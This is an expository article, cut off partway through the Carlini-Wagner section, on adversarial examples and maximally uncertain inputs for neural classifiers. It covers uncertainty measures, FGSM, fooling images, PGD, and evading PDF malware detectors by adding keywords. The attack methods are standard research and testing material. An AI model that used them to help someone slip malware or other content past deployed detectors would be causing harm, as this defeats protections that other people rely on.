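# Adversarial examples and the generation of maximally uncertain inputs for deep neural networks

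## Classifiers, input gradients and measures of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The same kind of search can also produce a maximally uncertain input, for which a chosen measure of the model's uncertainty is as high as the search can make it within a stated set of allowed inputs. Both are useful to attackers, and to developers who want to find a model's weak spots before someone else does or identify new data worth collecting.

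Adversarial examples and maximally uncertain inputs both belong to adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems. It separates poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model, from evasion, where the attacker can change only the inputs to a trained model. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, so their effect depends on how the fixed network's output changes with its input.

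### From an image to a loss

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for each of C classes. For images, x is a long list of pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Layers of arithmetic, governed by adjustable numbers called weights, turn that list into C scores called logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

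pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie.

Training a network requires a measure of how bad its answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. Each training step computes the gradient of L with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes giving how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, which gives one slope per pixel.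 If a pixel has a slope of 3, brightening it by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the loss.

In a single-layer classifier with two classes, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w₁ for the first class and w₂ for the second. If the first class is correct, the gradient of the loss with respect to either set of weights is a multiple of the input x. The gradient with respect to the input is (1 − p₁)(w₂ − w₁), where p₁ is the predicted probability of the first class. This input gradient points from the weights of the correct class towards those of the wrong one, and it shrinks as p₁ rises. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but backpropagation computes both gradients in the same backward pass through the layers. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, changes the input by one step in the direction given by the signs of the input gradient.

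### Budgets, goals and access

The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the alteration. A norm measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Two alterations can be the same size under one norm and very different sizes under the other. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the L2 norm is 1 and the L-infinity norm is 0.01. If only one pixel changes, from black (0) to white (1), both norms are 1.

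The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm that the attacker may use. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes the attack in the usual geometric way, as a search inside a ball of radius ε centred on x. Although nobody believes that real attackers obey this limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends it because a precise limit makes robustness computable in principle. The paper argues that a model that resists every change within the ball may still fail against a realistic attacker, but that a model that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. The second claim looks weaker than the first because, as the same paper points out, research on adversarial examples often tacitly assumes that the attacker edits the pixels directly, which someone who has to work through paint and a camera lens cannot do.

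A budget is one part of a threat model, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any incorrect class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class the attacker chose beforehand. These are the same task when there are only two classes, but with a thousand classes, any of 999 outputs counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

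Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, which for Vassilev and colleagues includes any defence its owner has added. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send it queries. Some systems return probabilities (score-based access), and others return only the winning label (decision-based access). In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

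A black-box attacker cannot backpropagate through the model without its weights, so must get gradients another way. The crudest method is to change one pixel slightly, query the model again and see how the score changed. For an image with 10,000 pixels, this takes about 10,000 queries per gradient. Vassilev and colleagues therefore name the number of queries as the primary challenge in black-box attacks. The attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and hope that the result transfers to the target.

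Researchers use white-box attacks to measure defences, though such attacks are often unrealistic as models of real crime. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the standard reasoning: full knowledge of the model allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement of a defence, and a defence that depends on secrecy becomes vulnerable once the secret is known.

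### One search with two objectives

The methods for finding either kind of input are attempts, by different means, at one problem:

maximise J(x + δ) over all allowed δ

A perturbation δ is usually allowed if its norm is at most ε, but the limit can take other forms, such as requiring a physically possible arrangement of atoms. J is the loss for an untargeted attack, the log-probability of the target class for a targeted attack, and an uncertainty measure U for a maximally uncertain input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives this last objective a switchable sign, so that one formula covers both raising a model's reported uncertainty (an underconfidence attack) and lowering it (an overconfidence attack), whether or not the predicted class changes. For deep networks J has many local peaks, and a gradient search may stop on a minor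 one, so a "maximally uncertain" input is the most uncertain one the search found.

The most direct choice for U is predictive entropy, the spread of the final class probabilities:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C classes are equally likely.

Making a network wrong and making it uncertain are different objectives. With two classes, both move a correctly classified input toward the decision boundary, but maximizing entropy stops there, while maximizing the loss continues into the wrong class. Suppose the network assigns the true class a probability of 0.99. The loss is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.056 nats. Both rise as that probability falls to 0.5, where they equal 0.693, the maximum entropy for two classes. Below 0.5, the loss keeps rising but the entropy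 falls. At 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the entropy is back to 0.056, because the network is now as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one.

Unlike the entropy of the model's prediction, the cross-entropy loss depends on the correct label. The similar names slightly obscure this difference. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) sets out the identity that cross-entropy equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) plus an entropy, but that entropy belongs to the reference distribution against which the prediction is scored. When the reference is a single correct label, its entropy is zero, so the loss equals the divergence between the label and the prediction.

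With more than two classes, an input on the decision boundary need not be maximally uncertain, and a large error need not be a confident one. An input on the boundary of a ten-class problem may split its probability evenly between two classes, which gives an entropy of 0.693, while the maximum is 2.303. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that attacks on the prediction lower its entropy as a side effect, since probabilities must sum to one. That holds for two classes once the attack is well past the boundary, and for a targeted attack that continues until the target class has nearly all the probability. But an untargeted attack on ten classes could leave 0.01 on the true class and 0.11 on each of the others. The loss is 4.6, as before, and the entropy is 2.23. The objective does not rule this out, so experiments are needed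 to find where a given attack ends up.

### Doubt and disagreement

High entropy can come from the data or from the model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal give the example of a coin flip, for which even odds are the best possible prediction no matter how many flips the model was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would remove, such as a medical classifier's uncertainty about scans from a machine absent from its training set.

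Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of model and the features it receives. For example, the outcome of a coin flip might no longer count as random if the model receives high-speed film of the flip.

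One set of probabilities cannot separate the two. Several networks trained on the same task can, at least roughly. Average their probabilities and take the entropy of the average, which is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. Then take the entropy of each network's own answer and average those, which gives the aleatoric part. What remains is the mutual information, the usual measure of the epistemic part:

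mutual information = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers

The table shows three pairs of networks on a two-class classification problem. The last column gives the ensemble variance, the spread of the two networks' probabilities for the first class around their mean.

| Answers of the two networks | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
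| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

All three pairs have the maximum predictive entropy, but mutual information distinguishes them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from knowing the model's parameters. In the top row, learning which network to trust reduces the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325. In the middle row it changes nothing, because both networks assign each class a probability of 0.5. Smith and Gal also describe mutual information as the information that a label for this input would provide about the parameters, which is why people like to use it when choosing data to label. They note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy,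 so an input with high mutual information must also have high entropy. The middle row shows that an input can have high entropy without high mutual information.

In the bottom row, the two networks predict different classes, yet their mutual information is close to zero. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known weakness, in which members with diffuse but distinct predictions produce a low score despite real disagreement. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a related objection, that mutual information is not at its highest under complete ignorance. For infinitely many networks whose probabilities for the first of two classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, mutual information is 0.193 nats. If half the networks are certain of one class and half of the other, it is 0.693 nats. Maximising mutual information therefore means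 searching for confident disagreement, which may not be the goal of the search.

That paper instead splits variance, class by class. In the top row, the variance of the label (counted as 1 for the first class and 0 otherwise) is 0.25, of which 0.09 is the average variance within each network's answer and 0.16 is the variance between the networks. Smith and Gal show that the variance between networks, summed over classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the table, the summed variance is close to the mutual information, at 0.32 against 0.368 in the top row and 0.02 against 0.020 in the bottom one. They are close because the networks' average probability for each class is one half. For networks that give the first class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, the mutual information is nearly three times the summed variance, so the two measures can rank inputs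 differently.

Variance also measures uncertainty when the network predicts a number, such as an energy, where entropy over classes does not apply. If each network outputs its own mean and variance, the average of the variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of networks or of classes, whichever is smaller. With five networks and a thousand classes, mutual information can reach at most 1.61 nats, while predictive entropy can reach 6.91. If two networks are both certain, their mutual information is 0 when they agree and 0.693 when they disagree. The aleatoric and epistemic figures are also not independent. When all the networks are very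 confident of the same class, so that total uncertainty is close to zero, the epistemic figure must be smaller than the aleatoric one. The paper proves exactly which combinations of the two figures are impossible only for two classes, but its experiments on image classifiers fit the result. As the networks grew from about 4 million to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to roughly 20%. Christensen and colleagues think this constraint is one cause of the fall, but not the only one.

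### Where the several networks come from

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The modeller starts with a prior distribution, updates it on the training data to get a posterior, and averages predictions over all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners average over a limited number of weight settings drawn from an approximate posterior.

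Monte Carlo dropout approximates uncertainty with little computation. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. The outputs differ slightly from pass to pass, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. However, the passes are all variations on one trained network, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

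An ensemble, or "deep ensemble", is several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Separate runs tend to settle on different solutions, so their predictions vary more than those produced by dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, with five members a common size, but add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. Five members need five times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each prediction. The same applies to a gradient search for uncertain inputs, which has to pass backwards through every member at every step.

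Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among all the inputs to which a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, it classifies about 80% correctly. Softmax outputs are not guaranteed to be calibrated. The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. For example, logits of 4 and 0 give a confidence of 0.98, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to 0.88. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that a model corrected in this way can still be confidently wrong when the data shift. Calibration is also an average over many inputs drawn from some source, so it does not guarantee reliable confidence on a single input that someone deliberately searched for.

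## The first adversarial images and the fast gradient method

Spammers were evading learned classifiers about ten years before researchers altered photographs to fool deep networks. Early filters added up a weight for each word in an email, so a spammer could misspell words typical of spam and add words typical of legitimate email. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the academic study of such tricks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past these linear filters and still leave the message readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

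*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, introduced gradients to this line of work. Its attack follows the gradient to lower a classifier's "malicious" score, and moves the input back whenever it gets too far from the original. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight.

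Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade, mainly because the search for evasive files was failing. Biggio and colleagues found that the network's output was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction. When they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often. It also worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's weights and used a substitute trained on only 100 files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded.

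### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took the problem to image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They wanted the smallest alteration δ that would make a classifier f give image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

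The requirement on the label is awkward for a gradient method, because a label changes abruptly and has no slope. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here L is the loss measured against the wrong label l, so lowering it pushes the network towards l. The constant c weights the penalty for changing the image. If c is too high, the label doesn't change, and if it is too low, the image changes more than it needs to. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which restates the problem with the squared L2 norm, describes searching for the c that gives the closest adversarial image. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The "box" is the allowed range of pixel values. As with other gradient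 searches on deep networks, the result only approximates the smallest change.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports attacks on three kinds of network. The first were small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The second was AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The third was QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights trained on frames from YouTube, with an added classifier that recognised cars. The paper reports a visually near-identical adversarial example for every image tried. AlexNet classified a varied set of altered photographs as ostriches. The average root-mean-square change was 0.0065 per pixel over 64 examples, which is less than two levels on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

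The harm from an adversarial change comes much more from its direction than from its size, so random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of several networks to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

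### The discovery of transfer

A more surprising finding was that examples made for one network sometimes fooled another. To find out whether this depended on shared training data, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. The first two were trained on the same half but had different layer sizes. The third had the same layer sizes as the first but was trained on the other half. The table gives the networks' error rates on test images altered to fool the first network. The right-hand column gives the error rates when the same alterations are scaled up.

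| Network tested | Smallest alterations (about 0.06 per pixel) | Enlarged alterations (0.1 per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| The network attacked | 100% | 100% |
| Same data, different layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| Different data, same layer sizes | 5.9% | 43% |
| Different data, random noise of the same size | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% figure is modest, given that the third network misclassifies 2.1% of unaltered test images. It is probably this low because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary will lie in a slightly different place. With the enlarged alterations, the third network's error rate is about sixteen times what random noise produces, although it shared no training images with the first.

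Some high error rates in these experiments reflect a classifier's poor accuracy on unaltered images rather than the transfer of adversarial examples between models. In a wider comparison, a heavily constrained linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for a two-layer network, and it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

Because adversarial examples transferred between networks, it was hard to blame them on the quirks of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they might form "pockets" that are extremely improbable under natural sampling yet lie close to almost every image, as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they did not understand how common such pockets were. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, the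 product of the eight bounds is nearly 800,000. This is too large to prove that small changes are harmless, but it doesn't prove that they are harmful either, because actual images may never produce a magnification near it.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and treat the loss as if it were linear near x:

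L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Now choose δ to make the sum as large as possible under an L-infinity budget, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. The pixels do not compete for the budget, so each term can be maximised separately. If the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The solution is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. With slopes of 3, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.01, the three pixels move by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.045. Under an L2 budget the pixels do compete, and the best δ is proportional to g itself, so that most of the change goes to the steepest pixels.

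The fast gradient perturbation exactly maximises the linearised loss, and computing it takes one backward pass. It only approximately maximises the network's real loss. But for logistic regression, a single-layer classifier with two classes, it maximises the real loss exactly, because that loss always rises with a score that is linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

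Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, about one level of an 8-bit image, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. These confidences imply that the network's predictive entropy fell from at least 0.68 nats to at most 0.09.

The same pattern held on whole test sets. MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave these results:

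| Model and data | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs near certain fixed points, and its confidence falls with distance from them. Changes allowed by budgets of this size are visible. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this budget by noting that the digits are nearly all ink or no ink and that people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixels, so it is not comparable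 with a figure on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

### The linear explanation

The success of such a crude step was the main evidence for Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. In a linear model, many tiny changes add up. Earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose every weight has size 0.01, with positive and negative signs mixed, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If each input moves by the full budget in the direction of its weight's sign, every input adds 0.031 × 0.01 to the score, and the total shift is

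3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If each input moves by the same amount in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned change is 55 times more effective than a typical random change, even though it moves no pixel any further. In a two-class model, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for the correct class. The aligned change can lower that probability to 0.39 and flip the prediction, while a typical random change leaves it between 0.61 and 0.63.

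Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the network as a whole is not. The rectified linear unit, the most common type of unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Designers chose such units because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image along the fast gradient direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly with ε and that the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This result is more consistent with errors filling broad regions than with errors lying in scattered pockets.

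Broad regions would also help explain transfer, if different networks learn roughly the same linear function from similar data. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a single-layer softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3%. Chance agreement would be far lower, so even the RBF network shared much of the others' behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

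### Objections to linearity

Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), call the formal argument unconvincing. One weakness is that the shift caused by an attack grows with the number of inputs, but so can the difference between the classes. With the numbers above, suppose that typical images of the two classes differ by 0.1 at every input, in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores are then about 3.1 apart, so each lies about 1.5 from a boundary halfway between them, and a shift of 0.96 does not reach it. With fifty times as many inputs, the shift and the distance to the boundary both grow fifty-fold, and the attack still fails. High dimension makes an aligned change far more effective than a random one, but does not guarantee that it will cross the boundary.

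Tanay and Griffin also construct classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples, and they point out that the altered 3s and 7s that fool logistic regression look very different from the altered photographs that fool GoogLeNet. They attribute adversarial examples to a decision boundary that is tilted and lies close to the data.

Measurements conflict on whether deep networks are linear around an image. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) found that a linear approximation held reasonably well for small changes to the parts of an image in which the network recognised an object, but that treating the network as linear everywhere gave errors orders of magnitude larger. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) points to plots in which the decision boundary looks approximately straight near random CIFAR-10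 images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation with a method for finding exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a straight line between two inputs. An image and its fast gradient counterpart lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed many more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the number of pieces does not show how much the slope changes from one to the next, and a curve made of many short segments can still be almost straight. The result does rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which the image and its adversarial counterpart share a single linear piece.

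Attacks that repeat the gradient step raise a stronger objection to the linear theory. If the loss were linear within the budget, one full-sized step would be the best possible attack. In practice, repeating smaller steps within the same budget does considerably better. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list this among the facts that are hard to explain with the linear theory.

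Linearity may explain the confidence of the mistakes better than the mistakes themselves. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested linearity alongside the requirement that the output probabilities sum to one. Both contributed to high confidence on adversarial examples, but neither seemed sufficient on its own to account for the loss of accuracy, and the two together had a stronger effect. The linear account correctly predicts that a single gradient step will often work and that the resulting error will often be confident, but it is not generally accepted as a complete explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the cause an open problem, and Salvatore and colleagues report no consensus two years later.

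### Fooling images

An adversarial example starts from a real image and stays close to it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped that limit and looked for any image that a network would assign to a given class with high confidence. They called the results fooling images, because people could not recognise the supposed object in most of them.

Two of their three methods used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output, not its gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It picks a stored image at random, mutates it, and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

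In the direct encoding, the algorithm mutated the pixel values themselves, starting from random noise, and the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, it mutated a small separate network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because one change to that network affects the whole picture, the results had symmetries and repeated patterns. The third method, gradient ascent, started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, computed the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to the pixels, and used it to change the pixels so that the probability increased.

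On an MNIST classifier, images evolved with either encoding reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 200 generations. Direct encoding worked less well on AlexNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images above 99%. Indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as the confidence for natural photographs. Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence.

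The patterned images often contained some fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, confidence usually fell a little, which suggests that the network relied on local features and only slightly on their arrangement. Some of these features were common to several networks. A second ImageNet network, identical except for its random starting weights, gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved on the first. But both networks were at least 99% confident in only about 6% of cases, which means that much of the extreme confidence was specific to the network on which the images were evolved.

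Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an extra class. On MNIST, evolution still found new fooling images with 99.99% confidence after each of fifteen rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but this improvement was limited because the retrained network had largely learned to recognize the pattern generator's style. It classified as "fooling" 45 of 70 pictures made with the same kind of generator, even though people had bred those pictures to look like real objects.

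### Confidence far from the data

A classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Fooling images show this, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it often takes no search to produce such an input. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and for 98.35% of them the network gave some digit a probability above one half. Its average confidence on those samples was 92.8%, so the average predictive entropy was at most about 0.42 nats, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.303.

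Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how such classifiers learn. Training sets the boundaries between classes, and each class then covers everything on its side, including vast regions that contain no data. Such a classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image, but not how probable the image itself is. Biggio and colleagues had made the same point about their PDF detectors, whose scores were almost unconstrained in regions without training files.

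Linearity makes matters worse because moving away from the data in almost any direction increases confidence. The exceptions are directions along the boundary, which a random direction is unlikely to follow. In a two-class linear model without constant terms, for example, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Doubling every input value doubles the gap and raises the confidence to 0.98, and multiplying the values by five raises it to 0.99995.

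The Gaussian samples contain negative values, so they are not valid images on the 0-to-1 scale, but the effect does not depend on that. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise within the valid range and used gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence in a chosen CIFAR-10 class above 90%. For a standard network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, the resulting images still looked like noise and varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Some of that spread comes from the random starting points, but it still means that almost any noise image has another image nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

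The RBF network gave none of the Gaussian samples a probability above one half. Goodfellow and colleagues could not extend this result to deep networks, because the deep versions that resisted attack performed badly even on their training data. Distance from the data is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, and a tester who wants a maximally uncertain input has to search for one by explicitly optimizing an uncertainty measure.

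## Attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and the defences they broke

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Typically, a defence resisted the attacks its designers tried but failed against a better one. Most methods for testing defences grew out of these failures.

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the usual test bed. According to Salvatore and colleagues, its most common setting is an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. The standard network in their experiments classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy at this budget is 0%.

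### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for such tests. Madry and colleagues gave it its usual form in 2017. It breaks the single step of the fast gradient sign method into many smaller ones:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
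3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and any pixel outside the valid brightness range returns to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then try again from other random starts.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and gₜ for the gradient at the current image xₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

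Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss. The table shows three pixels over two steps, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2. An arrow marks where the projection corrects a value.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 50 | 3 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 42 to 58 | 0 to 11 |
| Random start | 105 | 47 | 1 |
| Gradient signs at the start | + | + | − |
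| After one step | 107 | 49 | −1 → 0 |
| New gradient signs | + | − | − |
| After two steps | 109 → 108 | 47 | −2 → 0 |

Pixel B reverses direction because the attack computes a new gradient at every step. The fast gradient sign method computes only one, so it can overshoot. Suppose moving one pixel by d levels changes the loss by 6d − d². The slope at d = 0 is positive, so the fast gradient sign method moves the pixel by the full 8 levels, and the loss falls by 16. PGD moves from d = 0 to d = 2, where the loss has risen by 8. It then alternates between d = 2 and d = 4, because its 2-level steps skip the peak of 9 at d = 3.

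The random starts matter because the loss can have several peaks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recounts that Madry and colleagues found similarly high losses from many different starts. They therefore argued that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning it reliably approximates the worst perturbation a gradient-based attack could find. The argument depends on the loss having useful gradients and on a high loss meaning a wrong answer, and both assumptions can fail.

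### A loss on the logits

The cross-entropy loss flattens when a network is very confident of the correct class. In a two-class linear classifier, its input gradient contains the factor 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the probability of that class, so at p₁ = 0.9999 the gradient is only one ten-thousandth of the difference between the two classes' weights. PGD still works up to a point, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. But an attack that adds the loss to a penalty on the size of the change may barely alter the input, because the penalty outweighs such a small gradient.

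Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by computing their loss from the logits, before the softmax. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others. If the logits are 9, 4 and 1 and the target is the second class, f is 5. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and the search can then focus on shrinking the alteration. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake. As in Szegedy and colleagues' original search, the attack tries several values of c, which here multiplies the loss. To keep pixels valid, it writes each one as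 ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searches over w.

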